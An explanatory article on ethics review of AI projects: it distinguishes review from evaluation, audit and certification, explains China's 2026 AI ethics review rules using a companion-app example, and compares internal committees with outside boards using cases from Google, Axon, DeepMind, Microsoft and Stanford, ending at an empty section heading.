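# External and internal ethics review of AI development, and the accreditation of independent review bodies

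## What ethics review of AI is and who carries it out

In an ethics review of AI, reviewers examine a planned or running AI project against ethical criteria. They can approve the project, require changes or refuse it, or only give advice if they lack that power. Usually a committee reads a written proposal before work begins, a practice that comes from medical research. Most countries call this group a research ethics committee, and the US calls it an institutional review board (IRB). Some AI developers have set up their own committees on this model, and others can use an outside body.

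An ethics committee might review a company's tool for screening job applicants. The software scores each application and passes the top fifth to a recruiter, and nobody reads the rest. The committee would ask whether an employer may treat people this way at all and, if so, on what terms. It would ask whether applicants know that software rejects them and whether they can ask for a person to look again. It would also consider that the company trained the tool on past hiring decisions about people who never agreed to this use, and that a career gap may be a proxy for illness or childcare. The committee might approve the tool on condition that a recruiter reads a sample of the rejected applications, or it might refuse it.

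### Review, evaluation, audit and certification

Other specialists may examine the same tool, and people use the names for their work loosely. The kinds of work are easier to tell apart by the question each examiner answers and what the examiner can decide afterwards.

A model evaluator measures an AI system, and somebody else decides what to do about the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. For the hiring tool, an evaluator might feed in a few thousand test applications and count how often the scores agree with those of experienced recruiters, and how often women reach the top fifth.

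An auditor works from an existing written requirement. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. For example, a customer's contract for an AI tool might require that every group's selection rate be at least four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The auditor obtains the records, tests them and reports whether the tool meets the requirement, but does not judge whether the four-fifths threshold is fair. A certifier also works from a standard, but issues a statement that outsiders can rely on.

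| Activity | Question about the hiring tool | What the examiner can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | Should the company build or use it, and on what conditions? | To approve, require changes or refuse; in some cases only to advise |
| Model evaluation | How does it behave under test? | Nothing about the project; the evaluator reports measurements |
| AI audit | Does it, or the set of controls around it, meet a stated requirement? | Whether the requirement is met |
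| Certification | Does it meet the standard named on the certificate? | To grant, withhold or withdraw the certificate |

People use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. An auditor can check a tool against a code of ethics, which brings the work close to ethics review. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology, and "assurance" for those examinations combined with checks on the development process. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits of whole AI systems and found that nearly two thirds proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. They also note that practices called AI audits often lack independent oversight, which is a normal condition of an audit in fields such as aerospace. It is therefore safer to classify an examination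 by what the examiner asked and could decide than by its title.

The distinction also limits how far findings about audits apply to ethics review. Much of the recent research on outside checks of AI concerns audits and safety evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, deals with safety and security, and its proposal depends on having meaningful standards to audit against. Ethics committees often have no agreed standard for approval. Two competent committees can agree on every fact about a hiring tool and still disagree on whether an employer may use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of research ethics committees and AI, cites evidence that committee members differ substantially on whether researchers need consent to use social media data, even when they work from shared guidelines.

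Findings from audits about access and conflicts of interest probably apply to ethics review too, since a committee that cannot see the training data, or that fears losing a client, is in much the same position as an auditor with the same problem. Findings about accuracy apply poorly, because there is usually no right answer to check a committee's judgments against.

### The range of reviewers

The people who might review the hiring tool vary in how independent they are of the company that builds it. The project team is the least independent, and it can fill in a checklist or write a statement of the tool's likely effects. NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, required such a statement with every paper in 2020. Some researchers objected that it would become a box-ticking exercise, and in 2021 the conference made the topic part of a general checklist. A project team knows its tool best,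 but it is judging its own work and wants to finish it.

An internal committee is a review group that the company sets up and pays. The Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops in May 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions and interviewed eight experts. One company's committee drew its members from engineering, research, legal and operations teams. The corporate committees tended to have a broader scope than university ones, considering effects on society as well as the treatment of research participants, and one of them followed projects through several stages. Some could only make recommendations, while others could halt a project or send it back to an earlier stage. None of the corporate committees in the study had a lay member or an outside expert. The sample is small and the accounts come from the companies' own staff, but there is little public information to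 check them against.

Outside members make an internal committee somewhat more independent of the developer. For the hiring tool, the company could appoint an employment lawyer or someone from a charity for jobseekers. The committee is still internal, because the company appoints and pays it. A committee can also consult outside experts. One corporate committee told the institute that it had consulted more than 25 on a single biomedical project. Advisers have less influence than members because they have no vote.

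External review bodies are organisations that review other organisations' projects. US medical research has independent IRBs, which belong to no institution that conducts or sponsors research and usually charge a fee per review. China's 2026 rules on AI ethics review provide for service centres that developers can commission. A panel that a government department convenes is the furthest removed from the developer. The Chinese rules prescribe expert re-examination of this kind for listed high-risk projects.

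Some bodies do not fit neatly on this scale. In 2022 the UK's National Health Service (NHS) ran 85 committees that could review health research from universities, which puts them somewhere between a commissioned body and a government panel. Greater distance also does not necessarily mean more power, since an internal committee may be able to stop a launch that an outside body can only criticise.

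### Where the committee model came from

Research ethics committees developed in medicine, largely in response to scandal. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) traces the earliest formal ones to the US National Institutes of Health before the Second World War, where they reviewed high-risk studies in fields such as cancer. In 1947 the judges who tried Nazi doctors included ten principles for medical experiments in their verdict. These principles, known as the Nuremberg Code, made the subject's voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association adopted its own principles, the Declaration of Helsinki, in 1964. The 1975 revision gave independent committees the task of weighing a study's risks against its benefits.

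In the best-known American case, the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute spent forty years studying untreated syphilis in Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers deceived the men about the experiment and withheld the cure once one existed. The National Research Act of 1974 then required IRB approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department, and in 1991 a regulation called the Common Rule extended the requirement across the federal government. British ethics committees began informally in the NHS around 1966 and became formal in 1991.

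Under the Common Rule, an IRB has at least five members of varying backgrounds, one of them with no tie to the institution. They approve a study if it minimises the risks to subjects, those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, the selection of subjects is equitable and the researchers will obtain informed consent. Jordan reports that 11,913 IRBs were on the federal register by September 2019. The members normally judge a proposal once, before the research starts.

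### Why much AI work falls outside it

All of this assumes a researcher who does something to an identifiable person. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information.

Under this definition, the hiring tool project has no human subjects. The developer buys several hundred thousand old applications from which a broker has removed the names. Nobody contacts the applicants or changes anything in their surroundings, and the data formally no longer identify them, so no IRB has to review the project. The result would probably be the same if the developer had collected public career profiles instead. The company also pays for the work itself, while the Common Rule's requirement applies to federally funded research.

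The people with the most to lose are future applicants, who do not appear in the data. They could be harmed as a group, for example through slightly lower scores for older women, with the harm spread over thousands of rejections that each look unremarkable. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes harms that arise in the research process from lapses in research integrity and from effects on society. Committees have traditionally dealt only with the first. Image-recognition studies that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from pictures of people passed institutional review.

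The exemption for data without names also rests on the assumption that such data can't be traced to individuals, which has weakened. The World Health Organization's report on ethics oversight, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), describes a New Zealand researcher who, with a committee's approval, removed identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and made it available worldwide. A later project showed that X-rays of the same patient could be linked. Anyone with identifiable images of those patients could therefore have identified their X-rays in the set, and the hosting platforms were asked to take the data down.

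Two older cases in the report show how projects can miss review. In an experiment that did not involve AI, Facebook altered users' news feeds to test whether moods spread. Cornell University, whose researchers worked on the results, concluded that it had nothing to review because they were only analysing existing data. The AI company DeepMind received identifiable patient records from the NHS without the patients' explicit consent, and no research ethics committee approved the project. Such committees are meant to review the use of identifiable health records, so a narrow definition of human subjects cannot explain the DeepMind case. WHO suggests that both parties may have been willing to avoid review while the rules for AI research were unclear.

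The legal gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute described in 2022 is still largely open. According to WHO, most governments have neither issued nor revised national guidelines to cover AI-related health research. The Declaration of Helsinki, last updated in October 2024, does not yet fully consider research through digital tools, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not specifically address AI-related health research. Requirements also differ between countries, so the same study could need approval in India but not in the United States. India's medical research council, which published AI guidelines in 2023, requires ethics review even for the reuse of existing health data. US rules exclude de-identified health records, and Switzerland does not require committee review for anonymised data.

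Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, describe how the University of Oxford's central committee met with researchers in March 2024 to reconsider its procedures. Participants agreed that the established principles still hold for AI. Some warned against treating every project with an AI component as high-risk, because some uses, such as turning findings into pictures for an exhibition, hardly need full committee review. Oxford is now setting up a specialist advisory panel and a register of AI studies, and is examining whether to review fast-changing projects repeatedly. Participants found the wider effects on society harder to address. They could not say who should judge whether a project's energy use is justified, or at what stage. Kerasidou and her co-authors suggest that funders and the committees that control access to data may be better placed to consider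 such questions.

WHO also looks to funders, data access committees and journals to share the work, partly because AI speeds up research so much that a wider mandate could overwhelm ethics committees. It does not prescribe which AI studies a committee should see. It discusses sorting projects by risk, as the AI Act does. Less risky projects would still be reviewed, but faster, because a study that looks harmless can still spread wrong results. All of these proposals concern health or university research. Under research ethics rules, the developer of a commercial hiring tool still largely decides whether anyone reviews it.

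### Registration, designation, certification and accreditation

A developer that uses an outside review body needs a reason to trust it. Official or professional recognition can provide one, but it comes in four kinds that are easy to confuse.

Registration is entry on an official list and need not involve a test of competence. US IRBs must register with the federal Office for Human Research Protections. Designation is a public authority's decision that a body qualifies for a defined kind of work. If a labour ministry designated two organisations to review hiring tools, a favourable opinion from a third would have no official standing. California passed laws in 2026 on who may act as an AI auditor.

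Certification is a statement by a third party that a person, product or management system meets a standard. It can apply to the hiring tool, or to a member of the committee that reviews it; a member's certificate in bias testing is evidence about that member's training and no evidence about the committee. Accreditation works one level up. A higher body states that a reviewer or certifier is competent and impartial for a defined scope of work. The chain looks like this:

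```
accreditation body
    checks the competence and impartiality of
review body or certifier
    checks
the developer's project, product or management system

public authority:     designates the bodies that may do the work
registration office:  lists them, with or without a check
```

US medical research has most of these layers. Jordan names the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs as an accreditor and the Association of Clinical Research Professionals as a certifier, both non-governmental and separate from the federal register. The scope of an accreditation matters as much as its existence. A body accredited to review drug trials has shown that it can do that, but a company with a hiring tool would still have to ask what the body's members know about recruitment software.

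## How a review runs from application to follow-up: China's 2026 rules

China requires ethics review for many AI projects that human-subjects rules leave out. Its rules cover research and technology development at both universities and companies. They apply to projects in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. A hiring tool would probably need review, because reviewers have to consider whether a system gives people fair access to opportunities.

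The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, published the current rules on a trial basis in early April 2026. The rules are dated 20 March and took effect that day. *清风物语* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the official articles in Chinese. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) contains an unofficial English translation that also includes the annex, a list of high-risk projects. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the August 2025 draft. CSET was still translating the final text in May 2026.

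The 2026 rules build on the science ministry's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which sets general rules for all of science and technology. The 2023 rules still apply wherever the 2026 text has no provision. Some important details, such as the size of a committee and the majority it needs, appear only in the 2023 rules.

### Who reviews a project

Article 12 makes internal review the default. The leader of an AI project applies to their organisation's ethics committee. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee can't handle the review, the leader applies to a service centre that the organisation commissions. People who belong to no organisation also apply to a service centre.

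The rules do not specify who decides whether a committee lacks the expertise to review a project. In practice the organisation probably decides this itself, and a company with a lenient committee has little reason to seek review elsewhere. Some committees may well be weak. In Zhang (2026), published in *AI与伦理*, Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University calls the competence of Chinese ethics committees uneven and advises those without a suitable expert to hire an independent consultant. Liu was speaking about medicine, where committees have had much longer to learn the work.

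Article 9 of the 2026 rules requires organisations to set up committees in line with Article 4 of the 2023 rules. Under Article 4, an organisation that works in life sciences, medicine or AI must have a committee if its research touches ethically sensitive fields. Other organisations that need reviews may set one up. Jiang (2023), in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*, described the duty in the same way when the 2023 rules came out. The commentary by Geopolitechs describes a duty broader than the legal text, in which every university, research institution and company that develops AI has to set up a committee. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, gives a similar account.

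The August 2025 draft would have required a committee only from organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" (CSET's translation), which seems to mean those able to run one. The final version instead bases the requirement on how ethically sensitive the work is. Neither the 2023 nor the 2026 rules define "ethically sensitive", so a small AI company without a committee can't be sure whether it is breaking the rules.

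Provincial authorities and central government departments can set up service centres at existing organisations. The centres offer reviews, re-examinations, training and advice. They need written procedures and capable full-time staff, and the authorities supervise them. A centre may not both review and re-examine the same project, a restriction that was not in the draft. The rules do not bar a centre from advising on a project it reviews, so it could apparently help a company write its risk assessment and then approve the project.

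Under the 2023 rules, an organisation without a committee could commission another organisation's committee in writing. The 2026 rules mention only service centres. It is unclear whether a start-up can still use a nearby university's committee, which would matter a good deal in a province that has no centre yet.

### From application to decision

An application has three parts:

- a project plan, covering the aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, resulting products, and expected uses and users
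- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them, preventing harm and responding to emergencies
- a written commitment to follow the principles of AI ethics and research integrity.

Under the draft, developers were also to assess the risks of misuse and abuse. The final text mentions only risks from the expected application of the technology. A committee can still ask about misuse, but an applicant who follows the list may not have considered it.

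The committee or service centre then decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. If documents are missing, it must ask for all of them in a single request. The rules set no deadline for this stage.

Under the general procedure, the committee meets to discuss the project. A simplified procedure is available if the risks are no greater than those of daily life, if the team is making a small change to an approved plan, or if a follow-up review concerns a project that has not changed much. Two or more members then review the project and can approve it themselves, but they must pass it to a full meeting if they disagree, have doubts or reach a negative view. In public emergencies, reviewers should normally finish within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if experts have to re-examine the project afterwards.

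A committee has at least seven members, including people of different genders and some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a meeting. The committee needs expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and each meeting must include members from these different backgrounds. Outside advisers may take part but not vote. A decision needs two thirds of the members present, which means four votes if five attend. The rules reserve no seat for a layperson or a potential user of the product. Service centres have more freedom, because under the 2026 rules they "may", but need not, follow the committees' arrangements.

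Reviewers concentrate on six criteria:

| Criterion | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|
| Human well-being | Whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks |
| Fairness | How the team selects training data and designs the system, and what it does to prevent bias, discrimination and the exploitation of workers by algorithms |
| Controllability | Whether the system copes with unusual conditions, whether users can intervene, and whether the team has monitoring and emergency plans |
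| Transparency | Whether the developer discloses the system's purpose, logic and risks, and works to make the system easier to explain |
| Accountability | Whether logs make each stage traceable, and whether the staff are suitably qualified |
| Privacy | Whether the safeguards for private data are sufficient |

The draft had no separate criterion for privacy. The final list covers most of what an ethicist would want to ask, but it sets no thresholds or weights. Reviewers have to decide for themselves how much bias is too much, or whether a product's usefulness can make up for its being poorly explained. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, raised the general problem in November 2026 at the founding of China's first national society for science and technology ethics. Jiang said that ethical positions have principles but lack concrete measures,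 which makes them hard to put into practice (Liu, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*). The new society plans to work on guidelines and standards.

Reviewers have 30 calendar days from acceptance to decide. They can extend this for complex cases or missing material and must then set a new date, but the rules don't limit the extension. They can approve the project, refuse it, or require changes and a second review. Geopolitechs mistranslates the last option as "approval after modification". Under the Chinese text, a developer who makes the changes still needs another decision. The 2023 rules listed approval after changes and a second review after changes as separate options. The 2026 list is open-ended, so a committee may still be able to approve a project subject to changes, but the rules no longer mention this.

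An applicant who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee or centre that made it. If the grounds are sufficient, the reviewers must make a new decision within seven working days. Three days is short for a technical rebuttal, and neither set of rules provides for an appeal to anyone else.

### Follow-up and enforcement

After approval, the committee or centre reviews the project again, normally at least every 12 months. Under the 2023 rules, it considers whether the team has kept to its plan and carried out its safeguards, and whether the risks have changed. It can suspend or stop the project. Project leaders must also report changes in risk between these reviews.

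This suits AI better than a single review before the work starts, because a developer may replace the underlying model or find a new group of users within months. It still depends on the developer's honesty, because a developer that replaces its model has to report the change only if the risks change, and the developer is the first to judge whether they have.

Organisations that work together on a project can recognise each other's reviews. In Zhang's article, Liu Junrong supports this as a way to save time but warns against using it to skip review.

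The 2026 rules have no penalties of their own, as SESEC points out. They refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The 2023 rules list the violations more fully, including starting a project without approval, going beyond what reviewers approved, obtaining approval by deception and obstructing a review. Reviewers can also be punished for helping a developer obtain approval dishonestly or neglecting their duties.

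### Expert re-examination

For some projects, approval by a committee or service centre is only preliminary. Experts convened by a government department must then re-examine the case. The annex lists the development of:

- human–machine integration systems with a significant impact on behaviour, emotions, and life and health
- algorithms, applications and systems that can influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness
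- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The 2023 list already had very similar entries, alongside four on biology and medicine. Expert re-examination of AI therefore predates the 2026 rules, which create a separate list for AI and allow service centres to do the re-examination.

Most organisations apply to their province. State-owned enterprises under the central government, and universities, research institutes and hospitals attached to central bodies, apply to the relevant national department. The panel has at least five experts, including specialists in the technology, ethics and law. Members of the committee that made the first decision can't take part, and panel members have to declare any direct interest.

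The experts receive the original application and the committee's preliminary opinion. Their main task is to judge whether that opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules, so they check the first review more than repeat it. They can ask the committee or the developer to explain. At least two thirds of the whole panel must then support a verdict of agreement or disagreement. The department must return the result within 30 days of receiving the request.

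The original committee or centre formally makes the final decision "based on" the experts' opinion, though it could hardly approve a project that the panel had rejected. After approval, follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

China already has registration, filing or approval procedures for synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI services. Under Article 26, a project covered by such a procedure may not need expert re-examination if the procedure already includes ethical requirements. This exemption avoids duplicate work, and it could cover many chatbots and content feeds, including some with the greatest influence on public opinion. The rules don't explain how thorough the ethical part of the other procedure must be, or who decides whether it is enough. A committee or centre must still carry out the first review.

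### An example: a companion app from a firm of twelve

A firm with twelve employees and no ethics committee wants to build an app that people can talk to when they are lonely. The app would remember earlier conversations, send messages unprompted and speak like a close friend.

The project almost certainly needs a review, because users may become dependent on the app or rely on it in a mental health crisis, and the rules aim to protect health and dignity. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), which covers the pilot programme that followed the rules, describes emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent risk of AI.

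The firm should also have had its own committee if its work is "ethically sensitive", and there is a good case that it is. But a committee needs at least seven members with the right mix of expertise, which is a lot for a company of twelve. Commissioning a service centre is more practical. Article 12 allows any organisation without a committee to do this, whatever the reason it has none.

In its project plan, the firm would describe the model it uses, where its training conversations come from, how it will test the app and who it expects will use it. The centre would probably want to know whether teenagers are among the expected users. The risk assessment would have to cover dependence, harmful advice and the intimate details users reveal. The firm would also need a plan for responding when a user talks about suicide, and for noticing if people start to withdraw from friends and family. The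 last document is the signed commitment.

It is much harder to tell whether experts must re-examine the app. It clearly aims to affect users' emotions, but it may not count as a "human–machine integration system". The phrase could refer only to devices that connect closely with the body, which would exclude a chat app on a phone, or it could also include software that forms a close and lasting relationship with its user. The 2023 list has a separate entry for clinical research with invasive brain–computer interfaces, so the phrase presumably covers more than brain implants, though not necessarily chat apps. The firm would also have to know what counts as a "significant" impact, and whether a system must affect behaviour, emotions and health together or only one of them.

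The other two entries fit less well. Private conversations are unlikely to mobilise the public unless the app becomes very popular and starts to influence its users' views on public affairs. An app that decides on its own how to respond to a suicidal user might count as an autonomous decision-making system in a setting with health risks. Under the 2023 rules, the committee judges whether a project belongs on the list, and here the service centre would presumably make that judgement. Given the official concern about emotional dependence, a cautious centre would probably refer the app to the experts.

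If it does, the ordinary timetable looks like this, assuming the firm requests re-examination on the day it receives the preliminary approval:

| Stage | Time limit | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The service centre accepts the application | None | Day 0 |
| The centre makes its preliminary decision | 30 days | Day 30 |
| The province returns the experts' opinion | 30 days | Day 60 |
| The centre makes the final decision | None | After the opinion arrives |

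The longest ordinary route takes about 60 days, plus the time the centre needs for its final decision. If the centre first refuses and the firm wins an appeal, the process can take as many as ten more working days, or about two weeks, for a total of around 74 days. Without re-examination, the review takes 30 days.

The actual wait could be longer, because the count doesn't include any extension or the time needed to prepare the papers and get the application accepted. If the centre asks for changes, the firm has to make them and return for another review, for which the rules give no separate deadline. The province may also need to find other reviewers for the re-examination if it has only one service centre, because that centre has already reviewed the app and can't re-examine it.

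The exemption might shorten the process, because if the app has to go through a filing procedure for generative AI services and that procedure covers ethics, the firm could argue that re-examination is unnecessary. So one firm might face a 30-day review with yearly follow-up, while a similar firm in another province faces a 60-day review with follow-up every six months.

### Practice so far

On 9 May 2026 MIIT announced a pilot of the rules. It ran from 1 June to 30 November in provinces that host national pilot zones for AI. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) described it as requiring companies and research institutions to review their AI activities across key industries.

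SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) gives the most detail on the pilot. Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to help organisations set up ethics committees and direct organisations without a committee to local review centres. Each province also had to carry out at least three expert reviews. Three is enough to try out the procedure but too few to show how consistently experts apply it. MIIT wanted the pilot to produce a database of cases and more than five standards. It planned to use the expert reviews to update the list of high-risk projects, and to check progress every month.

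The cities report to the ministry after the pilot. Those that do well can expect public recognition, favourable policies and funding. This gives them a reason to take the work seriously, but also to present the results as a success. A high number of completed reviews would be weak evidence of quality unless the cities also report how many projects they changed or refused.

Little information about results is public. At a press conference on 26 August, MIIT's vice-minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising reviews in several cities. 成都商报's account, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026), contains no figures on registered committees, open service centres or refused projects. The pilot ended only days before this was written in early December, so results may still be published.

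One prominent service centre was still being planned in August. According to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, which leads the scheme, intended to speed up work on the centre in the second half of the year. The centre would both review AI projects and advise companies, so the lack of a rule on combining the two would matter in practice.

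### Fees, accreditation and independence from the state

The 2026 rules do not state what service centres may charge or who pays them. An organisation "entrusts" its review to a centre, which could mean either a paid commercial service or a free public one. The rules promise more support for small and medium-sized firms but do not specify any. The companion app's firm can work out how long the review should take but not what it will cost.

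The rules also do not provide for the accreditation of service centres. Centres must register on a national platform, submit annual reports and have capable staff, but the rules set no qualification or examination for those staff. The rules encourage certification of an organisation's system for managing AI ethics, not of a centre's reviews, and MIIT wanted the pilot to try out such certification.

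Public authorities set up and supervise the service centres and can ask them to re-examine projects, so the centres are not independent of the state. The ministries decide which projects need re-examination, and government departments convene the experts. State involvement may help reviewers resist pressure from a powerful company, but it offers much less protection when the government itself wants a system built, for example to monitor public opinion, or when the developer is a state-owned enterprise. According to CSET, the draft is partly meant to ensure that AI does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". Reviewers with that aim could reject a project for political reasons that an ethics committee elsewhere would not accept.

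Outsiders would find it hard to detect either problem. The 2023 rules require reviewers to publish their procedures, but neither set of rules requires them to publish their decisions. Committees and centres report to the government platform, and ministries share the registration data with one another. Unless the authorities release more information, outsiders cannot compare how often internal committees and service centres refuse projects, or how often the experts overrule them.

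## When outside review is preferred to an internal committee

China's 2026 rules send a project to an outside reviewer only if the developer has no ethics committee or its committee can't handle the case. A developer with a competent committee may still have good reasons to choose outside review. The choice depends mostly on how much the reviewers know about the project and what they would lose by rejecting it.

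### How the two kinds of review work

An internal committee can start early, for example by reviewing a hiring tool while the team is still choosing the training data and can swap datasets in a week. Six months later, the same change means retraining the model, repeating the tests and explaining a delay to customers. The members also know the system, or know whom to ask. They may remember that a component failed an earlier review, and they can ask another question the next day without first negotiating a contract.

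Members of an internal committee work for the organisation whose projects they may have to stop. If they refuse a project, the company may lose a launch, and the managers accountable for that loss also decide the members' pay and promotion. This can affect their decisions even if nobody threatens them. A member who expects management to overrule a refusal may instead ask for a small change, to keep some influence over later projects.

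Outside reviewers risk less personally by refusing approval, at least if the developer isn't one of their main clients. They can also compare developers, whereas an internal committee would be very unlikely to get the information it needed from its company's competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). All four companies answered METR's detailed questionnaire. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answers contained information missing from public documents.

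However, outside reviewers usually arrive after the main design decisions have been made, need time to learn the system, and depend on what the developer shows them. An outside reviewer whose income comes from the developer may also be less free to refuse approval than a senior employee with a secure job.

### What happened to company boards and committees

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google chose the members, and the council had no decision-making power. One appointee declined the seat within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before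 its first meeting.

The case of Google's council shows how fragile a board is when a company alone appoints it. Many employees rejected the choice of members, nobody outside Google had a stake in keeping the council, and the company could end it with a short statement. The council never examined a project, so the case provides no evidence about the quality of outside advice.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted much longer. Axon set up the board, which was also advisory, in 2018 and appointed outsiders, including academics and people with police experience. In 2019 the board recommended against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children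 and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools, a much broader use than the one the board had voted on. Within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

The members could resign publicly because they did not depend on an Axon salary. Employees would have had to give up their jobs to do the same. Resigning gives a board little power, though, because it can do so only once and the company can then appoint new advisers, as Axon did. The earlier success did not last either, as police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list in December 2025.

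DeepMind has relied mainly on its own staff for ethics review. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014, but never published the names of the members. DeepMind later formed an internal committee of researchers, ethicists, and security and policy staff, which met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Few outside bodies could meet a developer that often. Before it released AlphaFold's predicted protein structures in 2021, DeepMind also consulted more than 30 outside experts on the benefits and risks. DeepMind has mostly written publicly about projects that went ahead, so it is hard to know how often the committee stopped one.

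DeepMind also appointed nine outsiders in 2016 to examine its health work and publish their findings. The panel ended after DeepMind announced in late 2018 that the health team would move to Google. A reorganisation was enough to remove the reviewers, though nobody had accused them of doing the job badly.

Microsoft set up an internal committee called Aether in 2017 to advise its leadership on AI. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales on its advice. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft did not name the customers. Since 2019 a separate office has reviewed sensitive uses, such as those that could injure someone or affect their legal position. Microsoft reported more than 900 submissions in its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI, which is more than an outside panel that meets a few times a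 year could have handled.

A company can also close its internal ethics teams. In early 2023, during wider layoffs, Microsoft closed a team that had helped product designers apply the company's ethical principles. The review office and Aether survived, but the staff of both could see how easily the company might close them too.

All four companies kept the power to make the final decision. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the company's decisions on individual posts, which is a rare case of a company accepting binding outside decisions.

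### Ordinary review boards

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary committees because boards that work quietly rarely make the news. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) covers less visible boards, using interviews from July to September 2023 with 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight described a board that reviewed algorithms in their organisation: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government.

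Some of the eight boards examined every algorithm, while others read documents or waited for developers to ask for a review. Five could make decisions, by majority, unanimity, consensus or the judgement of the co-chairs, and the other three could only advise.

Five of the eight boards were made up of volunteers, and on the other three, serving was part of the members' jobs. Those three could all make decisions, while the three advisory boards all relied on volunteers. With so few boards this may be chance, but it would also be expected if organisations that take review seriously give their boards both time and power. One interviewee said it was hard to get timely contributions from volunteers, whose main jobs came first.

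Both finance boards had to approve models by consensus. Banks face outside supervision of how they use models, which may explain why these boards had power. If so, internal review works best when an outside body can punish the company for ignoring it.

Several interviewees stressed the value of involving a board from the planning stage, and some boards reviewed a project at several points in its development, which supports the main argument for internal review. But Hadley and her co-authors also found that financial pressure was the greatest challenge to responsible AI work inside organisations, which supports the main argument against internal review. Seven of the interviewees without a board thought having one would be promising, and only one disagreed, because the organisation was too small.

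The study can't show whether the boards prevented harm. The researchers deliberately recruited people likely to take part in responsible AI work, and the boards had few useful measures of success. One board counted the problems it caught before deployment. A finance board considered itself successful if there were no public failures, but a careless company could also avoid those by luck.

### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

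A committee has more influence if a project must go through it to get funding. Stanford University tried this with its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described in *Ethics and society review* (2021). The review covers effects on society that an ordinary IRB leaves out. Under US federal rules, IRBs should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as risks of the study.

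The first programme covered grants from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute first judged the proposals on their merits, then withheld the money while a panel of Stanford academics from different fields reviewed the ethics. Each team wrote a short statement about the risks to society and to particular groups, and how the team would reduce them. If the panel was satisfied, it recommended releasing the money. Otherwise it discussed the problems with the researchers and asked for changes.

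In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six proposals for large grants and on ten of the 35 for smaller ones. It eventually recommended funding all 41. Of the researchers who answered a follow-up survey, 58% thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

The panel refused nobody, which might mean it was too lenient, but this is less worrying than it would be late in development, because the researchers had not started work and could still easily change their plans. The survey is weaker evidence, since the researchers were judging their own projects and might want more money from the same institute. They also reported only whether the design changed, not whether the change made the project safer.

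The panel was internal to Stanford but independent of each research team, and its influence came from the funder. A company could copy this by withholding a product team's budget until an internal committee approves the project. Management could still overrule the committee, but it would have to do so openly instead of letting the team carry on. An investor or public-sector customer could impose the same condition.

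### Embedded evaluators

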